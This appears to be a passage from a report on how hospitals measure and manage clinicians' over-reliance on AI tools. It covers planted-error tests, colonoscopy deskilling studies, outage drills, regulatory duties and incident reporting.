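Planting many more targets might make staff check more carefully, which is one of the aims of TIP. In one set of laboratory experiments that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images. Chen and Howe tested a steadier supply of planted targets by having participants, mainly students, search for simulated tumours in noisy images. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images,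 and planted ones raised the proportion containing a target to 44%. Compared with ordinary double reading, participants found more tumours but raised almost three times as many false alarms, and they were no better at telling tumours from background. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

A test of reliance would need far less than 44%, but the false alarms are a useful warning. The department gets about 490 correct outputs a month. If planted errors made staff suspicious enough to reject 5% of these instead of 2%, they would wrongly reject about 15 more a month. That is more than the ten natural errors they could catch, so the test would do more harm than good if both kinds of mistake were equally serious. A department should therefore track under-reliance during any live test and stop planting errors if it rises.

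### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose staff catch all 30 errors in a test. The department can then be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 10%, because a group that misses 9.5% of errors would still have a 5% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Dividing 3 by the number of errors gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 errors without a miss, and ruling out one above 2% takes 149.

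Finding out whether checking has got worse takes more. If p₁ and p₂ are the true miss rates in two periods, the number of planted errors needed in each is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With the 7.84, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. For miss rates of 20% and 40%, n is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80.

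| Miss rates to tell apart | Planted errors needed in each period | Time at ten a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 80 | 8 months |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | 20 months |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 | 2 years 5 months |
| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 | 9 years |

A single department can therefore detect a collapse in checking but not a gradual decline, unless it shares its test with other hospitals that use the same tool. The formula also treats every response as independent. If each clinician gives several responses and some clinicians are consistently more careful than others, the department needs more errors than the table shows.

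These numbers are far too small to judge individuals. If 20 clinicians share 80 planted errors, each sees four. Someone who misses 20% of errors has a 41% chance of catching all four, and someone who misses 40% has a 13% chance. Buser and colleagues found that TIP scores needed about 100 projected items per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between people's scores reflected real differences. That is enough for a first indication. Where a score has consequences for the person, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 items. A clinician who met one planted error a month would take almost 18 years to see that many.

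### The ethics of planting errors near patients

Live tests involve some deception, because staff can't know which errors are planted. Chen and Howe told their participants about the fake targets, reasoning that a clinic could not deceive professional radiologists. The Boston study suggests a reasonable compromise, in which staff agree in advance to a period of testing but don't know which cases are tests. Airport screeners also know that TIP is monitoring them. Consent means little if refusing could damage someone's career, so a hospital should let staff decline without giving a reason and, as with usage logs, normally report results for groups.

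Asking patients for consent is harder, because a planted error in a real patient's discharge summary exposes that patient to a risk, however small, mainly for the benefit of later patients. The size of the risk depends on how reliably the safety catch stops the errors that doctors miss. Suppose a hospital plants 300 errors, doctors miss 40% of them, and the catch fails once in every 1,000 uses. The catch then has to stop 120 errors, and there is an 11% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.999¹²⁰). Many ethics committees would want a more reliable catch, or would limit the test to errors that could do little harm.

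The system must also reveal the error before anyone can act on it, and people can act on a draft before the doctor signs it. A nurse might open the unsigned draft and prepare the wrong dose, or the doctor might read it out on a ward round. Only the doctor under test should be able to see the altered draft, and the system should restore the original if she closes it or goes off shift.

In urgent work, a hospital can reveal a planted error too late to prevent harm. If it hid a triage tool's correct alarm to see whether the radiologist would find the bleed unaided, the patient could wait an hour before anyone learned the result. Hospitals shouldn't plant errors of this kind in real patients' cases. Even a fictitious emergency scan takes up a radiologist's time while real patients wait. The Boston study largely avoided these problems because its radiologists read screening mammograms in batches,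 hours or days after the scans.

A department with an emergency triage tool can instead test its staff in simulation, or have them review old cases at a quiet time with the tool's real mistakes left in. For screening and other work that can wait, adding fictitious patients to the live worklist gives more realistic results at little risk. Planting errors in real patients' drafts is hardest to justify, and a hospital should consider it only when a simulation can't answer the question, such as whether doctors stop checking at the end of a night shift.

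## What happens when the tool is taken away

Planted errors test how staff respond when the tool is wrong. A hospital also needs to know whether staff could still do the work if the tool produced nothing at all, which takes three figures. B is how well they performed before the tool arrived, A is how well they perform with it, and C is how well they perform later without it. A − B is the tool's help, and B − C is the loss of unaided performance. The fall in performance on the day of an outage is the sum of the two:

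A − C = (A − B) + (B − C).

Suppose radiologists found 80% of bleeds on head scans before their hospital bought a detection tool and find 90% with it. If they find 80% during an outage, patients are no worse off than before the tool arrived. If they find 70%, their unaided detection rate has fallen by ten points, a loss masked by the tool's help. A hospital that never measured the rate before the tool arrived could not tell how much of the drop from 90% came from losing the tool's help and how much came from a decline in the radiologists' own performance.

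C can fall below B even when staff still know how to do the job. They may have stopped paying close attention, or the hospital may have reassigned the person who did a manual check. This loss is usually called "deskilling", but attention may recover within a day, whereas a lost skill needs retraining.

### Polish colonoscopies with the tool switched off

The best-known figures come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection tools mark suspected growths on the live video. The standard measure of the doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

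Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres joined a trial in which the AI tool switched on or off automatically by date, so the endoscopists still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival.

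Before the tool was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the endoscopists missed every adenoma in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one.

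On days when the tool was on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). That is about three percentage points higher than on the off days, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but three points lower than before they had the tool. Either the endoscopists had become less thorough on both kinds of day, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, which would also cast doubt on earlier trials. A trial that compares patients examined with and without the tool in the same months measures A − C. If C has fallen below B, the trial makes the tool look more helpful than it is.

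### How strong is the Polish result?

The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), and adenomas were more than twice as common in patients aged 60 or over. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the researchers could not adjust for factors they had no data on, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

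The workload changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Total workload may have risen much less, because screening had stopped, but the pace of work and the kind of patient may both have changed. An endoscopist in a hurry could miss adenomas without having lost any skill, and the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out.

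*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the role of human judgement, adds that two secondary measures did not fall significantly, which it calls "difficult to square with genuine skill loss". This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that only just missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they were so rare that the data are compatible with a fall of nearly half.

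A more serious weakness is that much of the fall came from a few people. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Groups that start unusually high tend to drop back by chance, which may explain why the women's rate fell so far. This explanation is less convincing for the fall across all 19, because nobody had picked them for their high scores.

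If the fall was real, the endoscopists seem more likely to have become less attentive than to have lost ability. Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for 28 years, and they were still practising it on days when the AI was off. An experiment outside medicine suggests that effort can drop quickly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved 12 problems with an AI assistant, mostly doing better than a control group. When the researchers removed the assistant, the same participants solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more. They were unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions after only 12 problems, so they had probably become less willing to persist.

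The way a tool helps may also affect how well people perform without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help reduced students' later performance without it, but a tutor that guided students largely avoided this.

Budzyń and colleagues have since described their study as hypothesis-generating, in a reply to several letters. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists may shift their effort from spotting growths to exposing more of the bowel wall and judging which growths matter. That could be a good use of their time, provided somebody can still spot growths when the tool fails.

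### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had the tool, while they had it, and after it was removed. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Six of the endoscopists were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The main measure was the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is quicker to collect than the adenoma detection rate because it needs no laboratory result.

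| | Before the tool (B) | With the tool (A) | Later without it (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists (adenomas) | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 25.3% (186 of 734) | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced endoscopists (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |

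The seven inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with the tool. As a group they kept over half of the gain after losing it, at least partly because the better detectors did more of the examinations. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. If all seven had kept exactly their original rates, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. In Pedersen and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences between endoscopists, there was no significant change between the first and last phases.

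Among the experienced endoscopists, the tool made no significant difference while it was on, and C was close to B. This weakens the case that AI causes a lasting loss of skill, but it does not refute the Polish finding. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The measure also leaves out the smallest polyps. And if the experienced endoscopists mostly ignored the tool, as its lack of effect might suggest, they had not come to depend on it, so removing it would not have affected them.

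The two studies also tested different kinds of absence. The Polish endoscopists worked without the tool on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had lost it permanently. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade after the tool is removed. In the experienced group, the average examination in the last phase came about four months after the average examination with the tool, so a dip in the first few days would barely affect the results. The Norwegian findings are somewhat reassuring for a hospital planning to retire a tool, but the Polish findings are more relevant to a sudden outage, which also interrupts people who are used to having the tool.

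### Longer use, and staff who never worked without it

The longest follow-up, by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, tracked endoscopists at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal editorial on the study, unassisted adenoma detection did not decline, and endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved. However, the research team included developers of the tool. Endoscopists may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the tool.

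A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), is less reassuring. Endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the tool than with it, and the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high without it. The letter suggests that the tool may distract them with trivial growths. If so, A would be below B for the lesions that matter most, and removing the tool would help. But invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps, so a gap this large may mean that the patients differed despite the matching.

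Trainees who learn with the tool have no earlier unaided performance to compare against. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which people never develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it to them. To detect this, a hospital has to compare them with people who trained without the tool. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and reported that those taught with AI later performed better colonoscopies. The study included only six endoscopists, however, so one talented trainee could have changed the result. Recording some unaided work by every new doctor would at least give a department a baseline for each of them.

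### Three ways to use absence as a test

The simplest test is a scheduled session without the tool. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend such sessions in routine work or simulation, with separate audits of performance with and without AI. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) also proposes periodic sessions with the tool off. Staff may try harder than usual in these sessions, as in a simulation, so a good result shows that they can do the task but not that they would do it well on an ordinary night.

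Random withholding is more informative. A computer randomly picks some cases or days for the tool to stay off, so the patients, season and workload should be similar with and without the tool. The screen has to show clearly that the tool is off, or staff may take the absence of a flag as an all-clear.

This gives a fair estimate of A − C, but it cannot separate the tool's help from lost performance. That requires B, which the hospital has to measure before launch, for example in shadow mode. Comparing B with C then raises the same problems as in Poland. Tracking a similar department that never receives the tool can help with those problems. If its detection rate falls by four points over the same months and the first department's unaided rate falls by six, only about two points need an explanation specific to the first department.

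Random withholding also requires many patients. Distinguishing a detection rate of 28.4% from 22.4% takes about 820 examinations in each group, by the formula used earlier for planted errors. A department that does 50 colonoscopies a week and withholds the tool from one patient in ten would need more than three years to collect 820 examinations without it. If it withheld the tool from half, it would need about eight months.

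A hospital can study unplanned outages at no extra cost and observe staff working as they normally do. It can compare each outage with the same hours on several other days, matched for weekday, staffing and number of patients. But a network fault that stops the tool may also slow the scanners and the record system, and outages may be more likely when the department is busiest. Staff who receive a warning about the outage may check more carefully.

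Outages are usually too short to measure how accurate staff are without the tool. In the earlier example, 99.9% uptime left about 88 scans a year without it. If a tenth of them showed a bleed, there would be about nine bleeds. That might be enough to see whether radiographers had started phoning again, but not whether radiologists were missing more bleeds.

Some tools also fail on single cases but work normally on the rest. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of breast screening, excluded mammograms that had no AI output because of technical problems. A hospital could study such cases as small outages if it first checked that the failures were unrelated to the patients. For example, a scan may lack a result because the patient moved and blurred the image, which also makes it harder for the radiologist to read.

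### Withholding a tool that helps

Randomly withholding the tool is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it benefits patients. The ethical case for the Polish arrangement was partly that colonoscopy with AI and colonoscopy without it were both routine care.

The benefit in colonoscopy is disputed. Spadaccini and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. On those figures, withholding the tool from 100 patients would mean about eight fewer had an adenoma found. But the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely differed (0.16 with AI and 0.15 without), so the harm to those eight might be small. It is also unclear which endoscopists benefit. In the Danish trial *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, experts gained more than 12 percentage points and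 less experienced endoscopists had no significant gain, the reverse of the Norwegian pattern with the same product.

The evidence of benefit is stronger for breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. At those rates, a hospital that withheld AI from 10,000 women could find about 14 fewer cancers, even if it brought back full double reading. Without double reading, the women's scans would get less checking than those of either group in the trial. Before withholding any AI tool, a hospital should restore the safeguard that the tool replaced.

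A hospital can sometimes measure how well staff perform without the tool without depriving the patient of it. In breast screening, it can record the radiologist's answer before showing her the tool's. Colonoscopy needs a second person to watch the tool's output while the endoscopist works without seeing it, as in a study described by Spadaccini and colleagues. If the observer points out missed growths during the examination, the patient still benefits from the tool and the hospital learns what the endoscopist would have missed. This takes extra staff time, so it is practical for a few sessions a year but not for daily monitoring.

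For emergency tools, simulation is again the safer test, and the hospital can still learn from outages that happen anyway.

### What an outage drill should measure

An IT drill usually measures how long the system takes to restart. A clinical drill should also find out who notices that the tool has stopped, which manual checks resume, how long the backlog lasts and who can still do the task without the tool.

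Staff will find it hard to notice that a tool has stopped working if it normally raises few alarms. If a triage tool averages one alarm an hour, there is about a 5% chance that it will raise none in a given three-hour period even when it is working, so staff would have little reason to suspect a failure until about three hours had passed without an alarm. The stroke tool in Scaringi and colleagues' study raised six alarms in 27 days. At that rate, staff would have to go about two weeks without an alarm to have the same reason for suspicion. If a drill shows that people learn of the failure only from a message, the hospital has to make sure that the message reaches the radiographer and the night radiologist as well as the IT department.

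If the hospital wants to find out how long staff take to notice that the tool has stopped, it can't announce the drill to everyone. It can keep the real tool running and stop only the copy used for simulated patients. If it stops the real tool, an experienced radiologist who knows about the drill should read every scan as it arrives and be able to end the drill at once.

The department should list the manual checks before the drill, because afterwards people may remember only the ones they did. For the head-scan tool, the list might include radiographers phoning about suspected bleeds, someone sorting the worklist by urgency, and the emergency doctor calling if a report is late. During the drill, an observer records when each check starts and whether it works, because a radiographer who tries to phone but finds the number on the wall out of date hasn't restored the safeguard.

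The effects of an outage can last much longer than the outage. Suppose a team has ten discharge letters an hour to write. It can finish 12 an hour with AI drafts but only eight without them. After a four-hour outage, eight letters are waiting. The team then catches up by only two an hour, so the backlog takes another four hours to clear. The IT record covers only the first four of the ward's eight hours of disruption. Doctors who are trying to catch up may also sign the new drafts with less care.

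The drill should include people who joined after the tool arrived. If a fifth of staff leave each year, as in the earlier example, then after three years about half of the department will never have done the job there without the tool. In a weekday morning drill, senior staff may do all the manual work, which would hide their colleagues' inexperience. Repeating the drill at night, with the people normally on duty, would show whether the department can do the task without the tool or only its two most experienced members can.

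It should continue after the tool restarts. A triage tool may process all the scans it missed and send a burst of alarms, most about patients whom doctors have already treated but one about a new emergency. Somebody has to check which scans never got a result and sort the old alarms from the new.

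## Who must monitor, and what to do when reliance is found

Every test described so far needs someone to run it and someone with the authority to act on the result. The tool's maker can see how it performs across many hospitals, but not whether radiographers at one of them have stopped phoning. The hospital holds the logs and incident reports, and the department knows how its staff worked before the tool arrived. A clinician knows her own habits but not how many of the tool's errors she has missed.

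Most of the binding rules concern the product and the hospital's general management of risk. What directly concerns staff behaviour is mostly advice.

### Duties in Britain

UK law makes manufacturers responsible for post-market surveillance, which means tracking a device's safety and performance after sale. The Royal College of Radiologists distinguishes this from monitoring in daily use, which it assigns to hospitals and departments. Some hospitals also buy a platform that connects several makers' tools to the imaging system, and the platform's supplier may hold the usage logs. The contract should state who provides these logs. Otherwise, the department may not notice the omission until it needs the data.

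Since October 2024, hospitals have been legally required to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. For each product, it lists the company, the brand, the current version, and the years the hospital installed the original and current versions. This helps to trace a change after an update, but the inventory doesn't cover who uses the tool or for which patients.

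NHS organisations in England must follow the DCB0160 standard to manage clinical risk when they deploy and use health IT. The College expects hospitals to use it to check that a maker's surveillance is adequate and to manage any problems. A hospital could record "radiographers stop phoning about bleeds" as a hazard, with a person responsible for it and a way to measure it, but only if someone has identified it first.

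The College's own guidance is advisory. It addresses staff more directly, as it includes checking whether all users are using the AI as clinically intended. It also recommends that each department name one person to be responsible for monitoring and to report regularly to the clinical director.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on makers and "deployers", which include hospitals. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* explains that makers must also enable those people to be aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output.

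Article 26 covers the hospital as a deployer. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's operation based on those instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article requires a hospital to measure how often staff accept wrong outputs. If a maker included such a check in its instructions, such as a yearly re-reading of unflagged scans, the hospital would have to carry it out. But makers have little reason to add one, because the extra work might put buyers off.

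*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on makers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. Both criticisms seem right. A maker who warns a radiologist about automation bias still has no control over her workload on a night shift, and an inspector can confirm that the warning exists but not that she had it in mind while working.

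These duties do not yet apply to medical devices because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the August 2028 date applies to medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale.

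Even then, the Act will not cover every tool in use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A separate rule for systems intended for public authorities could matter to public hospitals.

The duties themselves may also change. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit specific AI Act requirements where device law gives equivalent protection, and according to Mondaq, the Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes a further proposal that would make device law the primary framework for medical AI.

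Hospitals already have a duty concerning staff training. The Act originally required deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy"; under the Omnibus, they must instead take measures to support its development. A hospital could probably comply by offering a good course, without checking whether staff caught more errors afterwards.

### Duties in the United States

The FDA regulates AI that counts as a medical device, including some decision-support tools. Joyce and colleagues point out that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and that some are not covered by any federal regulation.

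The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device rules. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images. It must also let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations so that they need not rely primarily on them. This second condition concerns what the maker intends, so a tool could meet it even if busy clinicians never looked at that basis. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption and relaxed its approach to some tools that offer a single recommendation.

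Fang and colleagues describe a shift among regulators towards overseeing devices throughout their life, but find few guidelines on how to carry out this oversight in real time. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in actual use, but this request places no duty on hospitals.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and other organisations. They ask hospitals to monitor quality, report safety events and train staff. In Joyce and colleagues' summary, AI safety events include unsafe recommendations, performance failures and near misses. The first two are failures of the tool, so a reporting form built around them could miss the phone call the radiographer didn't make.

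| Text | Legal force | Who must act | What it requires or advises about staff behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK imaging software inventory | Law | Hospital | Nothing |
| DCB0160 | Mandatory for the NHS in England | Hospital | Manage risks in use, which could include reliance |
| Royal College of Radiologists guidance | Advice | Department | Monitor whether all users use the tool as intended |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, from August 2028 for medical devices | Maker | Enable overseers to be aware of automation bias |
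| AI Act, Article 26 | Law, from August 2028 for medical devices | Hospital | Assign competent overseers and follow the instructions |
| FDA device rules | Law | Mainly the maker | No general duty for hospitals to measure reliance |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Voluntary | Hospital | Train staff and monitor quality |

None of these texts sets a required measure of over-reliance, so a hospital that wants to measure it has to assign the job itself. Joyce and colleagues recommend that each tool have a clinical owner, who knows the workflow, and a technical owner, who knows the software, with a separate team overseeing both. The clinical owner is the better person to track staff behaviour, because the software does not show when staff skip phone calls. The hospital also has to reassign the job when that person leaves.

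Individual clinicians still have a role in monitoring. AHRQ advises them to ask about a tool's limitations, watch its output closely when information is lacking, and share what they notice. It would be unreasonable to expect more from clinicians who never learn about the errors they miss.

### How far practice lags

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring their AI, largely because many of their projects were still in early validation. This reason is more defensible than neglect, but validation is also the best time to record what staff do without the tool.

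Chow and colleagues interviewed radiologists with experience of or interest in AI, who were probably more likely than most of their peers to monitor it. In a larger 2022 survey cited in the study, 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. The interviews are more than two years old, and more departments may monitor now.

The most common method among those interviewed was to compare past AI results with the radiology reports by hand. As the pneumothorax example showed, that comparison makes a tool look better when radiologists defer to it. Others saved interesting errors for discussion, surveyed staff or recorded corrections to the AI's measurements. None of these methods directly tests whether radiologists still catch the tool's errors.

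Some systems have a button for agreeing or disagreeing with each AI result. One radiologist objected that some people click and others don't, and that people tend to click on errors. Suppose staff disagree with 50 of 1,000 results and click for 60% of those, but for only 10% of the 950 they agree with. The button then records 30 disagreements and 95 agreements, a disagreement rate of 24% when the true rate is 5%. If staff later grow tired of clicking on errors, the recorded rate will fall even if they disagree just as often.

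Lack of time was the most common complaint. One radiologist had done the work unpaid and without recognition of the hours. Another said the supplier had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to give feedback. If a hospital names a lead but gives her no time for the work, she will probably write a policy document and do little else.

### Why incident reports seldom name reliance

Suppose the 78-year-old man from earlier restarts his blood thinner because an AI summary listed it as a current medicine, and he bleeds again. The nurse reporting this sees the wrong drug in a letter signed by a doctor, so she ticks "prescribing error". The investigator finds the signature and concludes that the doctor should have checked the letter. That conclusion is correct, but it gives nobody a reason to look for the AI draft or to ask how many other doctors sign drafts the same way.

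Joyce and colleagues note that staff may not know which parts of their work involve AI, so they may blame an event on something else or not report it. According to Chow and colleagues, there is also no agreed definition of an "AI adverse event", so a radiologist may not know whether a late scan counts. It is also awkward to write "I assumed the tool would catch it" about oneself, especially if a lawyer might read it.

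These filters can hide most of the problem. If reliance contributes to 40 events a year, and staff report half of them but mention the tool in only a quarter of those reports, the hospital receives five reports that mention the tool.

AHRQ recommends adding AI categories to incident systems and training risk managers to recognise how AI might contribute to harm or obscure its source. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety report. Joyce and colleagues write that when an event is flagged, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation, alongside the tool's clinical and technical owners. They also record cases in which nobody was harmed.

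The flag still depends on somebody suspecting the tool. A hospital could add it automatically whenever the patient's record contains an AI output, but as AI spreads, that would soon flag nearly everyone. It might work better to check a random sample of missed diagnoses and drug errors for AI involvement, whether or not the reporter ticked the flag.

British hospitals should also report such events outside the hospital. The Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to use the medical regulator's Yellow Card scheme or another incident reporting tool, whether or not the maker is involved. Its definition of an adverse incident includes events that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment, so a dangerous delay counts even if the software worked as designed.

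### From a signal to a decision

Suppose head scans at one hospital show a bleed in 300 adults a year, and the hospital's triage tool misses 30 of them. During six months in shadow mode, radiographers phoned the radiologist to report 12 of the 15 bleeds the tool missed. In the latest six months, they reported 5 of 15. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40, which is enough to justify a review but not to blame anyone.

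The clinical owner starts with the ten bleeds that nobody phoned about. In two cases the radiologist had already opened the scan, and in one the radiographer had told the emergency doctor in person. In two more the bleed was so faint that the radiographer hadn't seen it. The other five confirm unintended reliance, because the radiographers saw the bleed and expected the tool to move the scan up the list.

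She then judges the possible harm. The five reports were 20 minutes to four hours late, and all five patients recovered. But a four-hour delay could kill the next patient, and at this rate there will be about ten such cases a year. This risk is serious enough to act on now. If the habit had affected only scans that could safely wait until morning, she could have collected more data first.

Switching the tool off may not be the cautious choice. The table shows how many adults a year would have a bleed that the tool doesn't flag and the radiographers don't phone about, assuming that the two miss bleeds independently.

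| | Radiographers phone about 80% of bleeds | Radiographers phone about a third |
|---|---|---|
| Tool on | 6 | 20 |
| Tool off | 60 | 200 |

Suspending the tool would make things worse, even if every radiographer immediately went back to her old habits. The department should instead restore the lost check by telling radiographers that same day to phone about every bleed they see, whatever they expect the tool to do.

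If doctors were signing summaries with wrong doses but could write safe ones themselves, the hospital could suspend the drafting tool with much less risk. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to plan for pausing a tool, including a substitute workflow.

The department also has slower remedies. It could change the display to label scans the tool hasn't analysed as "not analysed", which would help with children's scans and failed analyses. A general warning on every scan would probably help less, because people stop noticing messages that never change. If the review had found that most of the missed bleeds were in patients with earlier brain surgery, the department could stop using the tool for those patients and have a radiologist read their scans first.

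Retraining could use the five cases, with names removed, to show radiographers what the tool misses. Joyce and colleagues also suggest removing access for serious misuse, but that would be unfair here because five people made the same assumption and nobody had told them it was wrong.

A manager might propose making the habit official, so that radiographers no longer have to phone. The hospital would have to validate the new use formally, and the proposal would probably fail because, without any calls, all 30 adults whose bleeds the tool misses would get no early warning. Using the tool for older children, as discussed earlier, is a better candidate for official approval.

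The clinical owner records the decision, tells the maker and counts the calls again after six months. She should decide beforehand what result would lead to a stronger measure. For instance, if fewer than 9 of the next 15 missed bleeds prompt a call from a radiographer, the department could require radiographers to tick "bleed suspected" or "no bleed seen" before sending a scan. The Royal College of Radiologists encourages departments to share audit findings, and its register of AI tools can help them find other hospitals using the same tool.

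### A first judgement before the advice

Recording an answer before seeing the tool's reduces deference, as the Columbia research found, but it has drawbacks. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it mattered when 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays saw the AI's advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion.

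Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the tool's accuracy. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a first judgement cuts the over-reliance rate from 60% to 40% but raises the under-reliance rate from 5% to 8%. Staff catch four more errors but reject about 29 more right outputs. The trade is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might be true when the error is a missed bleed, but not when it is a clumsy sentence in a letter.

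### Warnings on uncertain cases

Warning staff only about doubtful outputs would take less of everyone's time. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, developed at Stanford. Five additional AI models analyze each head scan alongside a commercial tool for detecting bleeds. If all five agree with the tool, the radiologist sees a message reporting increased confidence. If few or none agree, she sees a message reporting decreased confidence and reads the scan without relying on the tool. The system needs no access to the commercial tool's inner workings.

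The researchers tested it on 2,919 stored scans. The tool was wrong on 592, and at least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of those (77%). On the other 138, all five models agreed with the tool's wrong answer. The published counts and accuracy figures are consistent only if 117 of these were bleeds that the tool and all five models missed. A radiologist who skimmed because of the message of increased confidence would be most at risk of missing an error on these scans, many of which contained very subtle bleeds.

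The value of a warning also depends on what the tool reported. When it reported a bleed and 5% of patients had one, warnings could improve accuracy by a relative 38%, with false alarms in 0.14% of cases. When it reported no bleed at the same prevalence, the possible gain was only 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4%. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in a later policy brief that false alarms often outweigh the gains for negative results when bleeds are rare. This is unfortunate because staff are most likely to assume all is well when a triage tool flags nothing.

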